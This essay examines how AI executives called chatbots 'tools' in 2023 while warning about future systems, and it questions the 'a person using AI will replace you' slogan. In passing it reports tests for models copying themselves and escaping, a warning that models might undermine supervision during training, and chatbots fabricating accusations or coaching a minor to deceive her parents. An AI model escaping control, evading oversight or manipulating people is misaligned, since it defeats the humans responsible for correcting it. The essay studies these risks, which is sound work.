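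Mazie Hirono of Hawaii found the main weakness in IBM's plan. She pointed out that a person could ask the same system for a funny joke and for something that amounted to election fraud, and she did not see how a rule based on uses could separate the two. A general-purpose chatbot has as many uses as its users can think of, so its developer cannot list them in advance. Montgomery could reply that the fraud is still illegal, as it would be with any tool, but prosecuting the user afterwards would not stop the system from helping.

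She also told the senators that these systems were "within our control today". IBM's plan depends on that being true, because rules about uses work only if the people using a system determine what it does.

### Licences for future systems

Altman wanted licences for the technology itself, at least above some level of ability. He set out the plan most fully for John Kennedy of Louisiana, who asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to say in plain English what they would do. Hendrix records his three proposals:

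1. A new agency would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away.
2. The government would set safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before anyone deploys it. One test OpenAI had used was whether a model could replicate itself and escape "into the wild".
3. Independent experts, as well as the company and the agency, would check whether the model met the standards.

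The self-replication test checks whether a model could copy itself to computers that its developer does not control. A company can take a chatbot offline as long as it knows where every copy is running, but if a program could spread by itself, people would lose the ability to stop it. That ability was the sense of control Altman had been surest about with Fridman. When Blumenthal quoted him on the end of humanity, Altman talked about jobs and called GPT-4 a tool, but when Kennedy raised the same fear as a hypothesis, he proposed checking whether models could spread beyond their developers' control.

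The two answers are consistent if they refer to different systems, and Altman told Hirono that they did. He said the licences were "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI, which he thought governments should treat as seriously as other very powerful technologies. Hirono agreed, but said the possible harms would already be major by the time anyone was talking about AGI.

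Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked which AI models should need a licence, and Altman offered two possible definitions. The simpler one covered any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He preferred a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or being able to "persuade, manipulate, influence" what a person does or believes, though he thought this would be harder to carry out. He had already told Hawley that the persuasive power of existing models was one of his greatest concerns, so some chatbots then on sale might have needed a licence under his preferred definition soon, if not already.

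Hawley also asked about the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he thought developers should have to meet safety standards rather than pause for a fixed period. He expected that OpenAI would at some point find something it did not understand and would need to stop. Hendrix misattributes most of this answer to Hawley. Marcus had signed the letter but said he took it "spiritually, not literally". Booker thought no pause would happen, because nobody could enforce one and the developers were in a race.

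### A warrant, a drone and a bull

Ossoff raised the case of police who might ask a judge for a search warrant based on a model's prediction of what somebody would do, rather than on the usual kind of evidence. In Hendrix's version, Altman answered that people must "continue to understand that these are tools that humans use to make human judgments". He did not think anyone should be prosecuted on the basis of an AI system's output.

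Here "tool" is a sensible rule for how judges and police officers should use the software, but they can break it without any change to the software itself. A judge who signs every warrant the model recommends has stopped using his own judgement, even if each warrant still requires his signature. Yudkowsky's objection to approving an answer on trust also applies, because a prediction about a stranger's future behaviour is very hard to check.

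Graham had already described a drone that flies to coordinates someone has entered and fires a missile at a car while a person watches. He asked whether AI could let the drone choose its own target, with no human judgement involved. "I think we shouldn't allow that," Altman said. When Graham asked whether it could be done, Altman answered "Sure," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He thus accepted that people could build AI into a system that acts without a person directing each step. Whether AI remains a tool in his sense depends partly on what its owners connect it to.

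Marcus had offered a rival description at the start. "We have built machines that are like bulls in a china shop," he said, "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control." He was comparing chatbots to animals because of the damage they did, not claiming that they had feelings. One chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another had told someone posing as a 13-year-old girl how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. He also mentioned Auto-GPT, new software that let a model write code and use the internet with less supervision.

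Marcus's examples show that developers could not reliably predict or direct what their chatbots wrote, but not that a machine had resisted being switched off. So he and Altman could both be right, because Altman claimed only that people control how they use GPT-4, and Marcus was complaining about chatbots' output. Marcus also thought the companies were partly to blame. He told Booker that he would have temporarily withdrawn Bing after the Sydney episode, and that Microsoft's decision not to had persuaded him to turn from technical writing to policy.

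Toward the end, Marcus borrowed the phrase "counterfeit people" from an essay the philosopher Daniel Dennett had sent him. He said chatbots were not perfectly human-like but were good enough to fool many people much of the time. This is close to Altman's worry about mistaking a tool for a creature, though "counterfeit" implies that the blame lies with whoever makes the chatbot or passes it off as human. All sides agreed that people need to know when they are talking to an AI. Altman said so to Hawley, and Montgomery had asked for the same thing in her opening statement.

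### What Altman put in writing

In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) used the word "tools" throughout but never "creature". He called current models "large-scale statistical prediction machines" and compared them to a phone's autocomplete on a much larger scale. This description is more exact than "tool" and would have helped the senators more, because it explains why a model might produce a plausible street address that does not exist.

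He also wrote that OpenAI could not anticipate every use, abuse or failure of its technology, in large part because "these systems are still human-directed". They try to follow instructions, and the company cannot foresee what millions of people will ask for. On ABC he had cited much the same fact as evidence of human control. Both points can be right, since users' freedom to direct the system makes its behaviour harder for the developer to predict. His use of "still" also suggests that he did not expect human direction to be permanent.

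Altman (2023) answered the senators' follow-up questions on 22 June in *Questions for the Record*. At the hearing, he had told Kennedy that the law should require models to pass tests before release, and Kennedy now asked for a specific list of those tests. Altman replied by describing a process that OpenAI was "constantly refining". Sometimes the company set a numerical target, such as the share of harmful requests a model must refuse, and sometimes it judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. He enclosed the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's published report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, but gave no list of pass marks. He again limited his support for licensing to "future generations" of the most capable models.

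Durbin asked what a liability law should contain. Altman wanted AI companies, businesses that build on their models, and users to share responsibility according to the choices each controls. He asked lawmakers to recognise that the results of AI systems "respond to human-driven commands". A court might consider whether the developer had stated which uses it allowed and built reasonable safeguards, and whether the user had ignored the rules or got round the safeguards. He warned that a law could also be too lax, letting a company profit at society's expense.

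This is the tool argument in legal form. It works well for deliberate misuse, since someone who tricks a model into writing malicious software ought to carry much of the blame. It fits Klobuchar's case less well, because her staff gave an ordinary command and broke no rule, and the fault lay in what the model added.

Altman described the same systems differently when Blumenthal asked how AI companies should compensate the people whose work they train on. He denied that models copied or stored the text they were trained on, and wrote that in some ways training was "akin to a person participating in a foreign language immersion environment", who develops an understanding of how to speak, write and think in the new language. He hedged the comparison, and it may help a reader see why a model can produce sentences that were not in its training data. But it encourages readers to picture a student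 instead of the phone in the autocomplete comparison. Altman made it three months after telling Fridman that projecting "creatureness" onto a tool was dangerous.

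## Warnings about future systems from the same leaders

When Altman asked senators to license only future models, he repeated a distinction that OpenAI had been making in writing since February. Its leaders treated the chatbots then on sale as fairly ordinary products, and the systems they hoped to build next as a possible threat to human survival. OpenAI or its chief executive issued or signed four such warnings between February and July 2023. In the last, seven weeks after the Senate hearing, OpenAI admitted that it did not know how to control a machine much smarter than people.

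### OpenAI's four warnings

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February, the month of the Bing episode. The company hoped that AGI would be "an amplifier of humanity", much as Altman would soon tell ABC that he wanted an amplifier of human will. But it also warned that a misaligned superintelligent AGI, one far cleverer than people and not acting as they intended, "could cause grievous harm to the world". Some people in the field thought such dangers were fictitious. OpenAI wrote that it would be delighted if they were right, but would "operate as if these risks are existential".

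OpenAI planned to release increasingly powerful models one after another, so that people could find the faults and adapt while the stakes were low. It conceded that the balance of benefit and harm might shift "at some point" and promised to change its plans significantly if that happened, but did not explain how it would recognise the shift. It also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop training a model or withdraw one from use, but did not propose any.

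Scott Alexander objected to this in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that has no plans to stop drilling but intends to do an amazing job on climate change "at some indefinite point in the future". He feared that such a company would wait for a final proof of the crisis, which would never arrive. The comparison is a little unfair, since releasing a chatbot teaches its makers something about chatbots, as Microsoft had just learned, but OpenAI had not said which lesson would make it stop.

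On 22 May, six days after he testified, Altman published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written with Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder. This next warning is the clearest statement of the view that AI is a tool now and a danger later. The three defined superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wrote that existing systems also carried risks, but that these felt "commensurate with other Internet technologies". The comparison was badly timed, because senators at Altman's hearing had complained at length about social media.

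OpenAI's leaders proposed an international inspectorate for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would have authority over any project above a threshold of ability or computing power, and companies below the threshold would need no licences or audits. Much therefore depended on the threshold, which they did not specify. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted that they had not defined superintelligence either.

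Altman and his co-authors acknowledged that how to make a superintelligence safe was "an open research question". They also acknowledged that stopping anyone from building one would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might not work. Altman had told Fridman that OpenAI could take a model off the internet, but that is control over one product. He and his co-authors were much less sure that people could halt the development of superintelligence altogether.

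On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released the third warning, a single sentence. Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Hinton, Bengio and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. CIO Dive counted more than 300 names, including Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

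Altman signed the one-sentence statement exactly two weeks after telling senators to think of GPT-4 as a tool. He did not contradict himself, because the statement contains nothing about machines escaping control. Someone who feared that terrorists would use a chatbot as a tool to design a virus could sign it as readily as someone who feared a rogue machine. Because the statement is so short, it was easy to sign but is poor evidence of what any signatory expected.

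OpenAI dealt with loss of control directly on 5 July. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment (the work of getting AI to do what people intend), wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. They went on:

> "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI"

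Leike and Sutskever also had no way to prevent a superintelligent AI from "going rogue". They attributed this to the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that had made ChatGPT polite. It works as long as the people ranking the replies can tell which is better. They usually can when comparing two answers about houseplants. But if a model writes a program too long and complex for reviewers to follow, they may reward a version with a dangerous flaw because it looks tidy. Leike and Sutskever concluded that their techniques would "not scale to superintelligence". In a footnote, they added that future models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training.

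They planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one, run it on vast computing power, and have it work on the problem. They would use AI systems to help people judge other AI systems, search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious workings inside a model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and set a four-year target. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

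The announcement matters for the reassurances because OpenAI was using the same method to direct ChatGPT. The company was telling the public that this method would fail on some later model, but it could not say which.

### "Is this a tool or is this a creature?"

In June, between the extinction statement and the July announcement, David Remnick of the New Yorker interviewed Altman for the magazine's radio programme. WNYC Studios' *The Creator of ChatGPT on the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* is a rush transcript of the interview.

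Remnick told Altman that AI had already developed skills its makers had not expected, and that people worried it might break free. Altman replied that he kept "getting tripped up" over the question "is this a tool or is this a creature?" and had noticed that other people did too. He had presented this confusion to Fridman and the senators as a mistake other people made, but here he said he shared it. In the transcript, he warns people not to project "cretinous" onto the system, which is evidently a mishearing of "creatureness", the word he had used with Fridman.

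He answered his own question by saying that the system took in text, did "some complicated statistics on it", and put out more text. He said, "I don't believe we're on a path to build a creature here." He worried much more about people misusing the tool than about the "Sci-Fi-esque" possibility that it would wake up.

This reassurance went further than the earlier ones. Altman had told the senators that GPT-4 was a tool, but now he was predicting where the work was heading. His reason does not support this prediction very well. "Complicated statistics" is a fair description of how a large language model worked in 2023, but we can't tell what a program can achieve from the fact that it does arithmetic. Chess programs also do arithmetic, and they beat the world champion. Altman more or less conceded this when he said that "amazing emergent behavior" could come out of the statistics, that it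 could significantly influence a person's thinking, and that it needed a lot of constraints.

The prediction is still compatible with OpenAI's July warning about AI going rogue, because a machine could do damage its makers cannot stop without being a creature. But that also makes "no creature" much less reassuring than it sounds.

Altman was more specific about what would frighten him. In a discussion with Remnick about systems that learn new things on their own, he distinguished two kinds. One kind, faced with a question it could not answer, would read books, consult clever people and think harder. He expected this kind and felt fine about it. The other would be "off, writing its own code and changing its architecture", which he called "very scary to me". That change would be an observable sign that his reassurance no longer held, and he had rarely offered such a sign outside the Senate.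 But it is imprecise, because people were already asking chatbots to write code in 2023, and an AI engineer could ask one for help with the next model. There are many stages between that kind of help and a program that redesigns itself unasked, and Altman did not say at which of them he would start to worry.

### Amodei, Smith, Dally and LeCun

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) described bias and false information as present risks. Within two or three years, Amodei expected AI to be good enough at science for people to misuse it on a large scale, above all in biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether its models could supply the expertise needed to make a biological weapon. The models could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely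 and unreliably".

Amodei raised loss of control last. Most AI systems were "passive and merely converse with users", he wrote, but controlling them might get harder as they gained autonomy and the ability to act directly on the world. Autonomy is a better marker of danger than superintelligence, because an inspector can check which actions a system can take without anyone's approval, and doesn't have to measure how intelligent it is. Developers can also make an existing chatbot less passive by connecting it to other services, as OpenAI had started doing with its plug-ins in March, so by this marker the change from tool to danger was gradual and had already begun.

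He told the subcommittee that the risks from "truly autonomous models" were further off than two or three years, but perhaps not by much. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI X-risk* does not name him as the speaker, but the answer continues with Anthropic's proposals. He reasoned that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, each chip's speed was doubling every year or two, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates gives roughly a six- to twentyfold increase a year, so he advised Congress to write rules for the AI of 2025 or 2026.

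Amodei was also less reassuring than Altman about the present. He referred to "the current difficulty of controlling AI systems even where safety is prioritized", and thought strict tests might slow development substantially, which he said might be necessary. He wrote that it was hard to discover all of a model's potential bad behaviour without first releasing it widely. Four months earlier, Anthropic had advertised Claude's "high degree of reliability and predictability".

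Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, and William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, appeared before the subcommittee on 12 September. Neither led a frontier lab, but Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models and Nvidia made AI chips. In Gabby Miller's transcript for Tech Policy Press (2023), Smith said "Let's keep AI under the control of people" and urged Congress to keep the threats people feared in science fiction.

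Smith treated human control as something that engineers and lawmakers still had to secure. He wanted licences for advanced models and a "safety brake" on any AI that ran critical infrastructure, such as the electricity grid, the water supply or a country's self-driving cars, just as every house has a circuit breaker. The brake requirement depends on what the AI operates. This usefully covers simple systems as well as advanced ones, since a badly designed program can also cut off the water. It does not cover a chatbot that does harm by persuading people or writing malicious software.

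Dally went further than any other witness in denying the danger. "Uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality," he told the subcommittee. Blumenthal took him to mean that autonomous AI was science fiction and replied that science fiction tends to come true. Dally clarified that autonomous AI already existed, for example in self-driving vehicles, and that he had denied only that AI would get out of control. He said that a program takes an input and produces an output, and that the output can do no harm unless someone connects it to something harmful. Where the harm could be grievous, he said, people should put a human between the output and the consequence.

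Dally (2023) argued at more length in *Testimony of Bill Dally* that AI models would "never seize power by themselves", because they had only the power that people gave them. Limiting that power is sound advice for anyone designing a power station, but the forecast assumes that people will keep following the advice. Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2012 that they mostly don't, because waiting for approval is slow. The forecast also assumes that the person approving a system's actions can judge them.

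Parts of Dally's testimony are also in tension. He wrote that an AI "can do only what we train it to do", but on the previous page he had written that frontier models might have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities". He assured the senators that AI "resides exactly where we put it", but further down the same page he wrote that anyone could send AI software anywhere in the world at the press of a button and that the genie was out of the bottle. He needed the first claim in each pair to show that people were in control, and he used the genie remark to argue that America could not regulate AI by itself.

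Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist, not chief executive, at Meta, which trained frontier models. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed the extinction statement, but *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post about its release, described Meta as notably absent. In June LeCun told journalists that the fear of an AI takeover projected human nature onto machines. He has argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that intelligence alone does not produce that wish. In his view, a very capable machine would run in a data centre with an off switch, and nobody would have to build it if it looked unsafe.

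LeCun's argument is the most interesting of the reassurances because it covers future systems, while Altman's mostly covered GPT-4. LeCun was probably right that intelligence does not make a machine ambitious. But according to Hendrix, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who testified beside Amodei, told the senators that a system with no wish for power can still do great damage by pursuing a badly chosen goal. Social media companies had trained algorithms to maximise clicks, and the algorithms learned to do it by manipulating users. With large language models, Russell said, "we don't even know what their objectives are". They had learned to imitate people and had probably absorbed some human goals. If he was right, models might acquire human nature from their training text, whatever their designers intended.

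### Tools now, danger later

Altman's two messages are consistent, because current systems can be safe even if future ones would be dangerous. But if nobody specifies what separates a harmless system from a dangerous one, a company can call every new model a tool when it is released and say that the danger will come with the next one. No observation could then show that the reassurance no longer holds.

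Altman's own expectations made this more likely. *CEO of OpenAI (ChatGPT) Sam Altman Interview* (Picciano, 2023) reproduces part of a New York Times profile from that spring, in which Altman predicted a "very slow takeoff", a gradual rise from present AI to something far more capable. He also thought effective altruists exaggerated the dangers of AI, which members of this charitable movement had done much to publicise. OpenAI had written in February that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". OpenAI preferred a slow rise because it gives people more time to react. But a slow rise also means that no single release will look like the moment to react, unless somebody has chosen that moment beforehand.

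Several people suggested something that could mark the point at which an AI system stops being a tool. Altman's test for the senators, whether a model could copy itself and escape, was the most practical because a developer can run it before release. Russell wanted a compulsory kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or replicated itself. Anyone would recognise those events, but once a program has copied itself onto someone else's machine, the switch may not reach every copy. Other suggested markers were autonomy, from Amodei, and a program that rewrites itself, from Altman. None of them attached a figure or a pass mark, and none of the company leaders said he would stop calling his product a tool once it reached his own marker.

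The comparison with ordinary tools also becomes less convincing here. Willison (2025), a blog, quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, on a Google DeepMind paper that discussed AI as a possible adversary. Clark asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that as its cars got faster they might decide to run over crowds, and adding that this was "a long-term research challenge". Carmakers warn about brakes and bad drivers, not about future cars making plans of their own. Senator Graham's comparison with a ladder suited the chatbots of 2023 up to a point, but AI developers, unlike ladder companies, have teams working on how to stop future products from going rogue.

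### The words after 2023

Altman soon began to describe products that did more than answer questions. At OpenAI's developer conference in November 2023, he presented the company's new customised chatbots as precursors of agents, which he said would gradually learn to plan and to do more complicated things for users. In a January 2025 blog post, he wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, a phrase usually used for employees rather than tools.

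Sam Altman kept using the word "tool", and by 2025 he was applying it, with a qualification, to AGI, which no one had yet built. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) covered an essay he published that February, in which he suggested giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget" so that they could all use AGI. He wrote that AGI was in one sense just another tool in the long history of human progress, and in another sense the start of something really different. Two years earlier, OpenAI had promised to treat the risks of AGI as existential.

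OpenAI's company documents, by contrast, moved the danger closer to the present. In 2023 the company had compared the risks of existing AI with those of other internet technologies. OpenAI's later *How we think about safety and alignment* listed the kinds of failure the company saw "from today's AI systems", including misaligned AI as well as human misuse. Cyber Daily quoted another OpenAI text, which warned that AI systems might "operate beyond meaningful human oversight" as they became more capable and widespread. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* suggested that the whole field might consider slowing down as it approached systems capable of recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. On the radio, Altman had called something close to this very scary.

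In 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a note on the company's plans. Amir reported in *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, for the technology site TechRadar, that they rejected automating everything and were committed to delivering tools that people would use. "Tools" is Amir's paraphrase and may not have been their word.

In October 2025 Clark published a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, in which he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", using the word that Altman had rejected. He recalled being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom, which turned out to be clothes on a chair when he switched on the light. With AI, he argued, people had switched on the light and found that the creatures were real. He added that some of those who said AI was just a tool were spending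 a lot of money to persuade the public of it.

Clark and Altman meant different things by "creature", so Clark's statement contradicts Altman's only in wording. Altman meant a being with a will or feelings, while Clark meant a thing that its makers cannot predict. Clark added a note explaining that his argument did not depend on whether AI was sentient. He was scared because something very complex was going on inside the systems that nobody could fully explain or predict. GPT-4 could have been a creature in Clark's sense but not in Altman's, and Altman had told Fridman that OpenAI did not understand everything the model did. The word "unpredictable" would have made Clark's point without encouraging listeners to imagine somebody inside the machine, as "creature" did. Altman had warned about that mistake in 2023.

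In a 38-page essay in January 2026, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, Amodei criticised the exaggerated and almost religious language some people had used about AI doom in 2023 and 2024. But he thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* that June, he wrote that in four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. He compared political institutions trying to keep up with this to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

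Altman had described to Remnick a program that was off by itself, changing its own architecture. AI that writes most of a company's code is much closer to that than AI that answers an engineer's request for help, though it is not the same thing.

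## The slogan about being replaced by a person using AI

People who feared for their jobs in 2023 were often reassured with the slogan "AI won't replace you, a person using AI will." Like Altman's "a tool, not a creature", it puts a human in charge of the machine. But that human would still take your job, so the slogan offers little comfort, and many who repeated it meant it as a warning to learn the new software quickly.

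### Managers, radiologists, then everybody

The slogan is at least five years older than ChatGPT. The earliest known version with a firm date is in *The Business of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a Harvard Business Review article by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who studied the economics of technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The article ended by predicting that AI would not take managers' jobs in the coming ten years, "but managers who use AI will replace those who don't". It was out by 2 August that year, when Low (2017) quoted from it in a blog post, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Be the Business Technology of the Future*. Brynjolfsson and McAfee were urging executives to experiment before their rivals did, not trying to comfort anyone.

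Radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and scans, needed more reassurance. In 2016 Hinton had compared them to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. He thought it was obvious that AI would do their work better within five years. Curtis Langlotz, a radiology professor at Stanford, answered him at the profession's annual meeting in Chicago on 27 November 2017. According to Health Imaging's *RSNA 2017* (2017), Langlotz asked whether AI would ever replace radiologists and said no, "but radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't". He later told Book (2024) in an interview that the line came from one of his 2017 tweets. He did not give the exact date, so the tweet may have come before or after the managers' version.

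Langlotz (2019) also pointed out, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, that researchers tested programs on one disease or a handful, while a catalogue of what radiologists may find has nearly 20,000 terms. He wrote that AI was good at recognising "horses", or common conditions, but a long way from recognising "zebras", or rare ones. He expected AI to work like an autopilot, which takes over the tedious parts of a flight while a human pilot stays in the cockpit.

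Langlotz also cited bank tellers, the usual example of an occupation that survived automation. The United States had 60,000 cash machines and 485,000 tellers in 1985, and by 2002 it had 352,000 machines and 527,000 tellers. Official statisticians counted 600,500 tellers in 2008 and projected 638,000 for 2018, but the number fell during the 2010s as customers started banking on their phones. The example therefore supports his argument only for the first twenty-five years or so.

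His argument has held up better in radiology itself. In the 2024 interview, more than seven years after Hinton's forecast, he complained of rising workloads and "not enough radiologists". Stanford University's *Curt Langlotz in Washington Post* quotes his estimate that radiology accounts for more than three-quarters of the AI software American regulators have cleared for medical use. The specialty with the most AI products was therefore short of staff, which is good evidence that AI had not replaced radiologists. But the shortage is no evidence that radiologists who used AI had replaced those who did not, because hospitals short of staff need both.

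Earlier versions of the slogan were about managers and radiologists, but after ChatGPT appeared, it was about "you". *AI Won't Take Your Job, a Person Using AI Will* (Romero, 2024) describes how this happened online. People first said that AI would take your job. Then they noticed that ChatGPT could not count the letters in "strawberry", and the claim sounded silly. It was easier to believe that a stranger using a chatbot would take your job. Romero, who writes for a living, laughed at the idea that ChatGPT could do his job, but he could imagine a freelancer across the Atlantic using many bots to do the work of five or ten writers.

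Richard Baldwin, an economist at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, used the general version of the slogan in May 2023 at a World Economic Forum summit on growth and jobs. The forum's *Growth Summit 2023* (2023) quotes him in a passage about investing in workers' skills: "AI won't take your job – it's someone using AI who will take your job." Other participants disagreed sharply about whether AI would fully displace lower-skilled office workers or help people get more done. In Business Insider's *This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart* (2024), Baldwin said he wasn't sure whether he had coined the phrase. He compared AI to a lawn mower or a power drill, which makes a job easier without replacing the person using it.

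A few weeks later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, used a version of the slogan in a speech to graduates of National Taiwan University. Taiwan News dates the speech to Saturday 27 May, but Shin's *Nvidia's CEO just gave a graduation speech about the future of work* (2023) puts it on the Friday. According to Interconnected's transcript, *Jensen Huang NTU commencement speech 2023* (2023), Huang said that some people worried AI might take their jobs, but "someone who is an expert with AI will". Baldwin had referred only to someone who used AI. Huang also said that automation would make some jobs obsolete, and he closed by telling the graduates to run, because they were either running for food or running from becoming food.

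In August the slogan became a headline in the Harvard Business Review: "AI Won't Replace Humans — But Humans With AI Will Replace Humans Without AI". The blog Climateer Invest (2024) reproduces part of the piece and dates it 4 August 2023. It was an interview with Karim Lakhani, a professor at Harvard Business School, who said AI would lower the cost of cognition just as the internet had lowered the cost of sending information. According to HBS AI Institute's *HBR*, he advised business leaders to run internal training camps and find uses of AI for all their employees. ArnoldIT's *A New Fear* (2023) quotes him calling the transition "really inevitable" and remarks that the professor "reassures us (sort of)". The hesitation was justified, because cheaper cognition is good news for people who buy thinking rather than for most office workers, who are paid to do it.

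By September 2023 Axbom, a critic of the slogan, was complaining that people treated it as an obvious and irreversible truth. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the Google Brain project, used the slogan in a 2024 talk in Bangkok. He softened it with a "maybe", according to Slashdot's *AI Won't Replace Human Workers*. In 2016 Ng had predicted that AI would replace radiologists sooner than their executive assistants, one of the forecasts Langlotz was answering.

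Some websites credit the slogan to Altman. A column on the site of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, lists a version of it under his name without a date or occasion. No known speech, interview or post from 2023 shows Altman or any other frontier lab leader saying it. Altman's own answer about jobs that year, given to the Senate, was that GPT-4 was good at "tasks, not jobs".

### Three claims in one sentence

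Anyone who repeats the slogan as a comfort is making three claims:

1. AI does not displace workers by itself.
2. People who use AI outcompete people who don't.
3. If you learn to use AI, your job is safe.

Speakers often implied the promise of safety without stating it. But in *It's not AI that is going to take your job*, Mok paraphrased Baldwin as saying that people had nothing to worry about as long as they knew how to use AI. Baldwin's example was a nurse who becomes much more capable with a medical AI tool.

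The promise that using AI will protect a worker's job does not follow from the slogan's other two claims. Even if every worker who loses a job is replaced by someone who uses AI, the workers who were replaced might have used it too.

Sangeet Paul Choudary, a business writer, makes a broader case in *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job'*, where he calls the slogan "True, but utterly useless". His best example is the typist. Offices once paid for fast, accurate typists because correcting a document was slow and expensive. The word processor made corrections cheap, managers and everyone else began to type their own letters, and few offices still needed a full-time typist. That is why even typists who had sensibly learned to use the word processor lost their jobs, rather than because better typists were using it too.

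Choudary adds that workers may keep their jobs and still lose out. If a program lets an average worker perform like an expert, employers have less reason to pay extra for expertise. Baldwin saw this levelling as a benefit, saying AI gave more power "especially" to average workers. Both can be right, since an average worker's gain may come partly out of an expert's pay.

The slogan still has some use, because learning AI may be good advice for someone looking for work. Steve Kaufer, a co-founder of Tripadvisor, said on a podcast that he usually didn't hire software engineers who had not experimented with AI tools, according to Business Insider. This is direct evidence of non-users losing out, though it is one employer's account of his own hiring.

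The claim that AI does not displace workers by itself is also weaker than it seems. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) separates tools that people work with from tools that work without oversight, such as dishwashers and electronic toll takers. An electronic toll taker is a tool, but it replaced toll collectors without another collector using it. By 2024 some employers were describing AI in similar terms. IBM's marketing chief said automation had helped cut its human resources staff from 800 people to 60, and the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. Companies have reasons to exaggerate such figures, and Klarna's chief executive said in 2025 that the cuts had hurt quality and that the company was hiring people again.

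Using AI does not always make people better at their work. Axbom cited a study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of even very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 45.5 per cent.

The slogan also assumes that a person with AI is better than AI alone, as well as better than a person alone. People rarely mention this assumption, but The Algorithmic Bridge's *Here's Why We Are Living During the Most Beautifully Balanced Era* points it out and predicts that the period when it holds true will be short. In chess, a strong player with a computer could for some years beat the computer alone, but the programs then improved so much that the player had little to add. It is an open question whether office work will go the same way, because most jobs have no fixed rules and no agreed way to measure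 success.

### Ten people and a 25 per cent gain

Learning to use AI cannot protect everybody. Suppose ten people each produce ten units of something a week, and AI lets each of them produce 25 per cent more because all ten use it equally well. Eight people can then produce what ten did before. The 25 per cent is a modest assumption, equivalent to AI doing 20 per cent of each person's work. That is the lower end of the range Ng used when he said that a job would still be there if AI automated 20 to 30 per cent of it.

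Each unit now takes a fifth less labour. Suppose competition pushes the price down by a fifth too, to 1 ÷ 1.25 of what it was. The lower price attracts more buyers, and the question is how many. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, written here as *e*. If *e* is 0, people buy the same amount whatever the price. If *e* is 1, sales rise in the same proportion as the price falls, so customers spend the same total as before. With *e* constant, sales grow by a factor of 1.25^*e*. Each worker produces 1.25 times as much, so the number of people needed is:

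10 × 1.25^*e* ÷ 1.25 = 10 × 1.25^(*e* − 1)

| How strongly demand responds to price (*e*) | Units sold (100 before) | People needed (10 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 112 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 125 | 10 |
| 2 | 156 | 12.5 |

When *e* is below 1, people lose their jobs even though everybody uses AI. When it is above 1, the employer hires more staff. A company's payroll department is probably near 0, because nobody wants twice as many payslips when they become cheaper. Software may be well above 1, since many businesses want programs they could never afford. Bank tellers' first decades with cash machines looked like the bottom row. The machines made a branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired tellers for them.

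The same example shows why the slogan feels true to the people who follow it. Suppose only five of the ten learn AI, and demand doesn't grow. Those five now produce 62.5 units, leaving 37.5 for the others, or enough work for 3.75 of them. The employer can cut 1.25 jobs, and if it keeps its most productive people, the cuts all fall on those who didn't learn. Learning AI protected the five, but only because it put them ahead of their colleagues. If the others learn it too, the employer needs only eight people, and it can cut two jobs even though all ten people use AI.

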